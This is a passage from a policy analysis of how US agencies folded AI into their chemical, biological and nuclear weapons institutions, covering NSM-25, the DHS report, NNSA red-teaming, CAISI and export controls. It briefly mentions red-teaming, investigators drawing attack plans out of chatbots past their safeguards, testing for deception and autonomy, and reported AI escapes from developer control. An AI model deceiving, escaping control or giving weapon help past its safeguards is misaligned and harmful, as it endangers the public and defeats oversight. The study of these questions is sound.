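The CBRN tasks leaned toward biology. Biden asked for "a particular focus on biological weapons", and four of the tasks were about biology alone. Developers' interim reports had to include tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons, but did not have to include them for chemical or nuclear weapons. The CBRN category made the work easy to assign, but officials then put most of their effort into the part of the category where they thought AI mattered most.

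One of the biological tasks fits the institutional explanation poorly. The companies that sell made-to-order DNA did not fall neatly under any one agency, so Biden gave the lead to OSTP, a small policy office with no inspectors, and listed eight officials for it to consult. He could have done the same for the evasion of human control but did not, which suggests that the lack of an obvious lead agency was not the only obstacle. A defender of the explanation can answer that OSTP had earlier government guidance on DNA screening to build on and eight agencies with something to contribute, while on loss of control it would have had neither. That seems about right to me as a reading of the text, but we cannot tell from the text alone what the drafters considered and rejected.

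### Autonomous behaviour in the 2024 memorandum

Biden's order also started an interagency process to draft a memorandum on AI and national security, which the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy had 270 days to submit. Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, almost a year after the order, as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25).

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) divided the testing of frontier models among agencies much more precisely than before. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in the meantime, became the government's main contact for AI developers.

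| Danger | Lead agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, cyber and autonomous behaviour | AI Safety Institute | Seek to test at least two frontier models before their release | 180 days |
| Biological, chemical and cyber | AI Safety Institute | Tell developers how to measure these capabilities, as part of wider guidance | 180 days |
| Cyber | National Security Agency | Develop rapid classified tests | 120 days |
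| Nuclear and radiological | Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Seek to develop rapid tests, both classified and unclassified | 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Complete first evaluations, within 30 days of receiving a model | 180 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Report the findings to the president | 270 days, then yearly |
| Chemical and biological | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Draw up a roadmap for classified tests | 210 days |
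| Chemical and biological | Energy | Set up a pilot project able to run classified tests | 270 days |
| All that the AI Safety Institute assessed | AI Safety Institute | Report the findings to the president | 270 days, then yearly |

This was a real change on autonomy. The institute was to test whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, and whether they could automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous capabilities. Its permanent testing programme also listed "system autonomy" as a risk. By October 2024, a risk close to loss of control had a lead agency, a task and the same 180-day deadline as the institute's biological and chemical tests.

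The memorandum still gave more support to testing for weapons risks than for autonomy. The NNSA could use secret nuclear data and threat intelligence in its tests, and Homeland Security was to supply specialists who could interpret chemical and biological results. For autonomy, the memorandum provided no classified tests, no second agency with relevant expertise and no specific guidance on measurement. The institute was about a year old and depended on companies volunteering their models. The memorandum's wording on autonomy was also narrower than loss of control, because a model can autonomously carry out a malicious task while fully obeying the person who assigned it.

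All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office. The earliest was 21 February 2025, 120 days after he signed and a month after his term ended.

### The Homeland Security report

Officials finished the CBRN evaluation required by the 2023 order on time and discussed it publicly. The 180-day deadline was Saturday 27 April 2024. On Monday 29 April, DHS (2024) announced that the Countering WMD Office had completed its report for the president.

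Biden had told the Department of Homeland Security to consult experts from the Energy Department, AI companies, universities and independent testers. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* also lists think tanks and other government agencies as contributors. The department released the 24-page report to the public later, on 21 June according to MeriTalk, a trade publication, or on 24 June according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

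The office's main finding was that AI could lower the barriers for people who want to develop and use chemical or biological weapons. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) describes the office's concern about "cloud labs", which carry out experiments for remote customers. Attackers usually struggle to get access to a laboratory, and cloud labs might let them order experiments while hiding their identity. The office also thought that AI could make existing gaps in chemical and biological security rules more dangerous.

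The report was fairly restrained. Axios' *DHS* (2024) notes that the office observed high failure rates and made-up output in some chemical and biological models, though it expected them to improve. The office also wanted the government to use AI for defence, for example to trace an attack to its source or check compliance with weapons treaties.

The fullest account of the recommendations is FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The office proposed, among other things:

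- criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to a pathogen's virulence, out of public databases on which developers might train models
- a standard framework for outside testers to examine models before release, with reports of hazards afterwards
- training on CBRN threats for those testers, provided they passed a background check or held a security clearance
- "safe harbor" rules to protect people who report a danger
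- sets of questions for language models, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers

The last of these comes close to an AI weapons trigger. It includes a capability and a way to test for it, but no clear consequence for a model that crosses the threshold. FedScoop found it unclear what the proposal would involve in practice.

Much of the rest would have fitted AI into existing arrangements, as Allison's model of government predicts. The office wanted to add AI to the implementation plan for the National Biodefense Strategy and to three earlier national security memoranda. It also wanted agencies to agree on how to classify information about AI and CBRN.

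Although Biden had asked about all CBRN threats, the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. Its head, Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan, explained why in Nover's interview with her, *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. AI-assisted innovation was further along in chemistry and biology, and some models already contained relevant formulas. The Energy Department, which specialises in nuclear and radiological threats, was also writing its own classified report.

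Callahan said that studying AI had made her more optimistic, since making a weapon remained physically difficult and developers were keen to cooperate. She was not seeking new legal powers, at least at first, and thought officials could do a lot with existing laws, such as those on export controls and intellectual property. She did say it would be "great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in force. Congress had let this programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapse in July 2023, so the CBRN system had lost one of its established parts before the AI work began.

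The recommendations were not binding. A department spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would pursue them through existing coordination groups and include AI in its regular threat assessments. NSM-25 then gave Homeland Security its share of the work on classified chemical and biological tests. Little is documented after that because, after the report was published, the order behind it lasted only seven months and the office less than two years.

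This case supports the third premise, that governments used their weapons institutions for AI, and it shows how an existing office can make a subject easier to take up. A department with a specialist office produced an assessment in six months, without a new law or agency. However, because the office lacked a usable legal instrument, it could recommend thresholds for dangerous answers but not enforce them.

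### Four reversals

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had lasted less than 15 months. Rescinding it could not undo finished work, such as the Homeland Security report, but it removed the order as a basis for continuing duties, including developers' reports to Commerce and the yearly report on DNA screening. Trump left NSM-25 in place for the time being.

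In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation that would cut her office by more than 40% and, according to Defense One (2025), save over $700 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* described the plan for the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center as "refocusing functions". 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*, which carries reporting by ABC News, said Gabbard was dissolving the centre and moving its functions to a general directorate and the National Intelligence Council. She did the same to the centres for cyber threats and foreign influence. Her stated reasons were bloat, redundancy and politicised intelligence, so the closure does not look like a judgement about CBRN weapons or AI.

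Congress then closed the Countering WMD Office through a budget law. Homeland Security's yearly appropriations normally forbid the department to reorganise without permission. The administration asked for an exception to dismantle the office, and the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) reports that Congress agreed. *Public Law 119–86* (2026), which Trump signed on 30 April 2026, contains no separate funding for the office and relies on an explanatory statement to allocate its funds.

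That statement, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, divides about $375 million among seven parts of the department in 20 budget lines, none of which mentions AI. FEMA, the emergency management agency, received the most, about $217 million, for training, grants to cities and biological programmes. Customs officers took over the radiation scanners at ports. The department's policy office received about $33 million for planning detection systems and for CBRN risk assessment, the work most like the AI report.

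Congress also told the Secretary to appoint a coordinator for the whole department and to explain within 90 days how the department would avoid any loss of capability. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thinks some of the transfers make sense, such as giving the scanners to the people who use them, but expects counter-WMD work to lose influence because a civil servant has replaced an assistant secretary. As of May 2026, the office no longer existed, but the statute establishing it under an assistant secretary was still in force.

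Five weeks later, on 5 June 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. This fairly describes the emphasis, although Biden's memorandum had also pushed agencies to adopt AI.

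The public text of NSPM-11 retains no CBRN testing duty and does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, although the Commerce Department houses the AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The remaining testing mostly concerns whether AI systems are secure and reliable enough for the government's own use. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for this testing.

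Oddly, the new text has stronger provisions on control than on weapons. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and correct it when necessary, and must prioritize research on this. But these duties apply to systems that the government uses, and one of the main concerns is that a supplier might switch off or alter a system the military depends on, which is a different problem from a commercial model escaping its developer's control.

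NSPM-11 contains no CBRN duty, but the classified annex it called for within 90 days could contain one. Even without such a duty, the NNSA can keep testing models because the memorandum leaves agencies' statutory powers intact. Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, provides for voluntary government oversight of advanced models, largely on cybersecurity grounds.

### How durable is a bureaucratic home?

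The reversals affected the five parts of an institutional home differently. Mandates that came from a president's signature were revoked first and most easily. Much of the money and equipment at Homeland Security survived because someone still has to run the scanners and train the firefighters, but the senior seat in decisions was lost. AI work was especially vulnerable because it was an extra task for people with other jobs and had no budget line of its own to transfer.

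Older offices were not much safer from closure. The intelligence centre closed after two decades, while CAISI, which the government created specifically to test AI, outlasted both of the weapons offices that closed. The NNSA also survived, and its closure is hard to imagine because somebody has to maintain the United States' thousands of nuclear warheads. An office seems to be safest when no one can postpone its work or easily give it to someone else. Assessing a possible future threat can be postponed or reassigned, whether the threat is an AI-designed pathogen or a model that resists shutdown.

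These closures do not refute the institutional explanation, which concerns why governments took up weapons first and requires only that the offices existed in 2023 and 2024. The closures are also weak evidence for it. If offices cause uptake, uptake should fall when they close, and public CBRN duties disappeared over the same period. But Trump rescinded the 2023 order more than a year before Congress dispersed the Countering WMD Office, and the same administration wanted both changes, so a new president's priorities could explain both the closures and the loss of duties. A better test would be a country that closed its weapons office while its government and AI policy stayed the same.

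## Classified weapons knowledge and the testing of AI models

A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon needs experts who can judge whether the model's answers are correct. In the United States, most of these experts work for the government or its laboratories, and their security clearances forbid them to discuss the subject with outsiders. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has the experts that a developer lacks, so the developer has a practical reason to work with it regardless of what the president's orders require.

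### Secret from the moment of creation

Information usually becomes secret when officials decide to classify it. But as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes a category called Restricted Data secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The definition, which Cliffipedia's *Born secret* reproduces, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

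Anyone who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe that others will use it to injure the United States can go to prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. In 1979 the government sought such an order against *The Progressive*, a magazine whose writer Howard Morland had pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public material. Government lawyers conceded that the facts were available but argued that the danger came from combining them for the first time. The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

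Zhang and Henderson think the case matters for AI because language models are good at putting scattered facts together. On their reading, a model that gives someone bomb-making instructions may be communicating Restricted Data even if it learned only from public text. If anyone can download the model and extract the information, the weights (the model's parameters) might be Restricted Data from the moment they are created. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers are. A developer's published warnings about nuclear risk could even count against it, as evidence that it had reason to expect harm.

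They think a court would very likely find a violation, which may be too confident. The 1979 injunction was only preliminary, and the government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine. But lawyers do not need certainty to advise a company against having its engineers elicit bomb designs from a model and record the best ones.

### What a test gives away

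A good test is also useful to an attacker. If a tester writes a hundred questions about the steps at which real weapons programmes have failed, an attacker can learn from them which steps matter, even without the answers. The answer key is more dangerous, and detailed scores would show an attacker which model to use.

Measuring uplift is a separate problem, because a tester needs to know how far real weapon-seekers would get without the model. Intelligence agencies collect evidence on what such people have tried and where they got stuck, but Hersman points out that this evidence is highly classified. A company can therefore know its model's abilities fairly well and still have a poor idea of how much they would help real weapon-seekers.

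These obstacles are much weaker for chemistry and biology. The born-secret rule covers only nuclear information, chemists and biologists publish most of their work, and a company can hire virologists who have never held a clearance. Government help is nearly indispensable for testing AI models on nuclear weapons, and still very useful for chemical and biological weapons. This is a little awkward for the institutional explanation, because government controls knowledge most tightly for nuclear weapons, where AI probably adds the least danger. Weapons specialists expect AI to matter least there because the main obstacle is obtaining the material.

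### The NNSA's tests

In April 2024 the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Cleared staff could ask realistic questions and judge the answers within a secure system, which dealt with the problem of marking.

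These tests started six months before NSM-25 made nuclear testing a formal duty that the NNSA carries out for the whole government, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). Liang's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024) adds that the NNSA was to work with the AI Safety Institute and the National Security Agency on its rapid tests. Developers dealt with the institute first, so they did not have to work out which weapons office to call.

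For chemical and biological weapons, the memorandum first called for a roadmap, due in late May 2025, for classified tests. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024), the biological part had to cover which tests to run first and on what scale, how to protect sensitive material, and how to sustain the methods over time.

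The roadmap had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking the tests for offensive weapons work. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons, and a secret government laboratory that studies how well an AI model can help design a pathogen can look to other countries like a laboratory that is designing one. Open tests would be easier to explain but would reveal more sensitive information. NNSA staff have less of this difficulty because the United States openly maintains nuclear weapons, so its officials are expected to know how they work.

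### A classifier built from both sides

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic used the results to build a classifier, a smaller AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors, medicine or policy, much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to 21 August 2025.

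The two sides could not simply pool what they had. The NNSA could not hand over classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic describes the way round this:

1. NNSA staff drew on their red-teaming to write a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. They wrote it at a level of classification that they could share with the company.
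2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. They generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right, and Anthropic adjusted the system and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since all the errors came from the worrying prompts, these must have made up nearly three-quarters of the total. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts, so about 80 were probably harmless. That is a small sample for measuring false alarms, because a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in five.

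False alarms matter because real attempts are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects is a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon. A false-alarm rate of 2% would then produce about 200 false alarms for every real case. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of its real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations, including ones about news from the Middle East. A second system that summarises several flagged conversations together identified these as discussion of current events. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

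The classifier is a safeguard rather than a trigger, because it detects requests for help with a nuclear weapon but does not measure whether the model could provide that help. Still, the project is good evidence that existing weapons offices made AI work easier. The NNSA contributed a list that Anthropic alone could not have written lawfully or competently, and the company offered to share the approach with other developers through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

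### TRAINS

The AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency known more for measurement than for classified work. It had few weapons specialists, so it drew on other agencies' experts. On 20 November 2024 it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it would chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share experts and equipment, develop tests and carry out joint red-teaming. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

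The announcement lists the subjects for testing as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". Almost every named subject was already the responsibility of a member. The announcement does not name loss of control, although NSM-25 had directed the institute a month earlier to test whether models could act autonomously in dangerous ways.

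TRAINS gives some support to Allison's model of government, which could not easily explain why the United States created a new AI institute at all. The members of the institute's first national security taskforce, and most of its subjects, came from old offices. This doesn't prove the model, because a taskforce on national security would naturally recruit security agencies, and the words "and more" could include autonomy.

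### CAISI's third name

The AI Safety Institute has since changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and by late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI is still the more familiar name.

CAISI has no power to demand a model, so it relies on agreements with developers. In 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), these allow tests before and after a model's release. They build on earlier partnerships that CAISI and the developers renegotiated to match Lutnick's directions.

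NIST's public list of the unit's duties, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the lead only on unclassified tests. These are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples omit nuclear weapons, presumably because the NNSA handles them. They also omit loss of control, which may not count as "demonstrable" because it is so hard to test for. In March 2026 NIST (2026) named five focus areas for the unit, which concerned the adoption, security and protection of American AI and competition with China. None mentioned weapons or loss of control.

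CAISI's position weakened during 2026, at least in public. In June the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing The Wall Street Journal). The halt does not seem to have covered everything, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported order.

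Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked the unit to report informally to an office of the White House. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the AP report carried by ABC News, describes an organisation with little protection against such changes. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The unit's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British equivalent's.

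Critics of the new reporting line fear that officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be true. CAISI depends on companies for its models and on the president for its existence, so it has little protection if either objects to its findings. A statute would help. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. In August members of Congress asked why the public reports had stopped.

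CAISI has recently begun publishing guidance again. On 24 November it asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which contains draft practices for measuring uplift ("SI" stands for super intelligence). NIST has also announced key practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test models, a subject closer to loss of control than anything on CAISI's list of duties.

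### The DualChem benchmark

DualChem, a test of how AI models handle chemistry that could be used for good or harm, is the most detailed recent example of CAISI's weapons work. Scale AI released it on 28 October 2026 as the first product of a February 2025 research agreement with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the design. Experts wrote 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which models can learn to refuse. DualChem's questions are ambiguous and could come as easily from a drug chemist as from a poisoner.

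Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' assessments of a question's danger often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

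Scale describes this as a study of uplift for novices, but the scores do not strictly measure uplift because the test has no comparison group without a model. A score of 67% shows that a model knows a good deal of relevant chemistry, but not how much of it a determined novice could have found in a library.

FedScoop also reports that when Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, the government chose chemistry. This fits the institutional explanation, since officials were free to choose any area of national security and picked an established weapons category. But the project did not depend on a classified test environment, and a private company did much of the work. The government's main contribution on chemistry may have been deciding that the subject was worth testing.

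Scale keeps the questions private because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, and a model trained on the test questions will get an inflated score. This problem isn't specific to weapons, so any test of AI, including one for deception, may need some secrecy.

### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders cannot check a threshold that officials set in secret. The public will see only the decision, even if the threshold is so low that it restricts harmless models or so high that it lets dangerous ones pass. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined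 to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This secrecy also makes CAISI's reporting line more worrying, because nobody outside could tell whether officials had altered a finding.

Officials have good reasons to keep test questions and answers secret, but they could still publish how they test, who does the marking and roughly what result counts as dangerous. The draft guidance on uplift is a step in this direction. Congress's auditors have shown that the government can publish uncomfortable results too. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). People can learn from this, without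 reading the plans, that the safeguards failed.

Secrecy also leaves developers short of information. Zhang and Henderson want the government to state clearly when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy and how developers should test for it. Private conversations with officials may work for a handful of large companies, but a smaller developer may not know whom to ask. Such a developer could also do the most lasting damage if it publishes its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. Zhang and Henderson are not sure that restricting information will work if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets. In that case, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps, such as acquiring nuclear material.

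Hersman proposed a more ambitious remedy, an AI threat fusion centre, in July 2026, a month after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over their cyber capabilities. She compares that episode to a "pickup game" because the participants had no agreed facts and made up the rules as they went. In the centre, cleared staff from government and AI developers would see the same threat information before a crisis. The name recalls the fusion centres that American states set up after the September 11 attacks to pool police and intelligence reports. Hersman cites support from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wants a single federal point for information on AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which wants intelligence agencies to share more with developers.

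A centre like this would help the companies more than the public. Developers could learn which threats are realistic and design their tests accordingly, but outsiders would have one more institution whose work they could not examine. Companies that can afford cleared staff would benefit most. The centre would also depend on trust between the two sides, which Hersman herself thinks is running low. Her proposal still seems worth trying for biology, where the science is largely open but the intelligence about who might misuse it is not.

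### Who has the knowledge about loss of control

The centre would be less useful in testing for loss of control, because intelligence about hostile groups is little help in understanding a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Such testing requires access to the model, records of its training, and people who have studied how such systems deceive or resist correction. Companies have the models and the training records. Most of these researchers work for companies, universities and research groups such as Apollo Research, and no law automatically classifies their findings as soon as they are produced.

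This openness lets researchers publish a test for deception that others can repeat, criticise and improve, which they cannot do with the NNSA's tests. Companies keep some results private, but more for commercial reasons than legal ones.

A developer can test for loss of control without any agency's help, and so has less reason to involve one. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". According to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Companies could not police themselves in the same way on nuclear weapons, because they lack the knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer.

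The difference in knowledge explains why companies needed the NNSA, but it does not excuse governments from testing for loss of control. If anything, a developer needs an outside check more when it holds the model, the records and most of the experts. Governments can hire people with the relevant skills, as Britain did for its AI institute. American officials could have done the same, drawing on researchers who needed no security clearance to begin.

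## Export-control lists and the power to stop a model

The NNSA can judge whether a model contains too much information about nuclear weapons, but it has no power to keep that model off the market. US officials first forced leading AI models offline in June 2026, using export controls, which restrict what companies may send or disclose to foreigners. Governments created many of these controls to stop other countries from buying the means to make CBRN weapons.

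### Lists and catch-all rules

A control list names the goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to export. Two of the main international lists followed the misuse of civilian exports. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the leading exporters of nuclear equipment responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1984 UN investigators found that chemical weapons had been used against Iran in its war with Iraq. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies through ordinary trade, so in 1985 several governments began meeting, at Australia's suggestion, to agree on which chemicals to watch. They became known as the Australia Group, and later added pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment to their lists.

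The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 replaced a Cold War committee that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. It covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. None of the three groups is based on a treaty. Their members agree on the lists, and each government then writes them into its own law. In the United States, most of the dual-use items are on the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains.

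A buyer can get around a control list by choosing an unlisted item. In December 1990, with Iraq's weapons programmes in mind, President George H. W. Bush launched an initiative that added a catch-all control. Under the resulting rules, an exporter needs a licence for almost any item, listed or not, if it knows that the item will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For example, an exporter can ship an ordinary pump to a foreign brewery without a licence, but needs one to ship the same pump to a plant that it knows is making nerve agents.

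Exporters often don't know how buyers will use their products, and officials may have intelligence that they cannot publish. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. In August 2022 BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, several weeks before it published general rules.

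Under the deemed-export rule, the law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in Ohio can make an export to India by showing a controlled drawing to a colleague from Mumbai.

BIS has extended catch-all controls beyond CBRN weapons to cover military uses in China (2007), foreign military intelligence (2021), and supercomputers and advanced chip factories (2022). By the time frontier models became a concern, export officials were used to applying these controls to problems other than CBRN weapons.

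### How a list entry resembles an AI trigger

The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls one of its lists the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for international safeguards. Like an AI weapons trigger, a list entry consists of a description, a way of checking whether an item meets it, and a consequence, which for list entries is usually a licence requirement. Many entries include a number.

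| Item | Threshold | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion-resistant chemical reactors | More than 100 and less than 20,000 litres | Australia Group list |
| Maraging steel, which can be used in uranium centrifuges | Tensile strength of at least 1,950 megapascals | Nuclear Suppliers Group list |
| Weights of closed AI models | At least 10^26 computing operations in training | US rule of January 2025, now withdrawn |
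| Large AI models | At least 2 trillion parameters, or certain world-leading capabilities | Chinese draft of October 2026 |

The numbers for reactors and steel describe stable properties that make them useful for weapons. A 150-litre reactor, for example, has the same volume whoever uses it. A model's dangerous abilities, by contrast, depend on how people prompt it, whether they train it further and whether its safeguards hold. The two AI entries therefore rely mostly on size, which officials can check but which is a weak indicator of what a model can do in chemistry or biology.

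Export-control lists are also hard to apply to AI models because the models are so general. The lists cover agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, and equipment for growing them, but the closest category to a model is "technology", which American rules define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A frontier model may well contain such information, but mixed with unrelated material such as recipes and case law.

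Lists also govern movement, so an American company may own a listed reactor for decades and need a licence only when it sells the reactor abroad. A trigger such as OpenAI's, by contrast, can halt a model's development before anyone outside the company has used it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that export controls are designed for items that travel from one jurisdiction to another, but the leading closed models stay on their servers while customers around the world use their capabilities.

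### Attempts to fit AI in

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule mostly covered chips, but it also added entry 4E091, for model weights, to the Commerce Control List. The entry used the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order, 10^26 operations. BIS justified the control partly by the danger that advanced models would help non-experts develop WMD, and it also cited cyber operations and mass surveillance, though none of these was a criterion in the entry.

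The entry exempted models whose weights were already public. The exemption made sense for an export control, since nobody can recall published weights, but it left a large gap in the entry as a weapons control.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Lawyers often date the rescission to that announcement, but BIS did not formally remove the entry until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For the 18 months in between, model weights were on the control list but companies could ignore the entry.

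Also on 13 May 2025, BIS published guidance that comes closer than any other export measure to a CBRN rule for AI. BIS warned companies that they may need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a customer will use them to train AI models for WMD or military-intelligence purposes on behalf of parties based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Americans might also need a licence to support such training in other ways. BIS did not need a new law because it was applying its existing catch-all controls to a new kind of item.

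The guidance fits the institutional explanation very well, but it would cover few of the models that people worry about, because it depends on the purpose of the training and on what the exporter knows about it. A laboratory that trains a general-purpose chatbot and later finds that it is good at troubleshooting nerve agent production did not train it for a weapons purpose.

China's draft controls are closer to a list of AI capabilities. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Xie and Huang (2026) report in Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Details Revision of the Technology Export Catalogue* that China would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The bans would cover AI systems that generate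 and mutate malicious code, and the licence requirements would cover AI that helps find software flaws.

Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, adds that the ban would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for settings such as national defence. Models of 2 trillion parameters or more could need a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both over that size, but the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public.

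None of the AI technologies named in these accounts is specific to CBRN weapons. The draft covers pathogen-related technology but lists it under biomedicine. When the ministry explained the AI controls, it instead mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "ensuring that AI remains under human control". Its spokesperson also told Xinhua that countries should address the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control together.

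This is a problem for any version of the institutional explanation that assumes an export-control office naturally thinks of AI in terms of CBRN. But the ministry's language may not reflect its motives. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of China's competition with the United States, and a licence to export a model does little to keep it under control at home.

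### The letter of 12 June 2026

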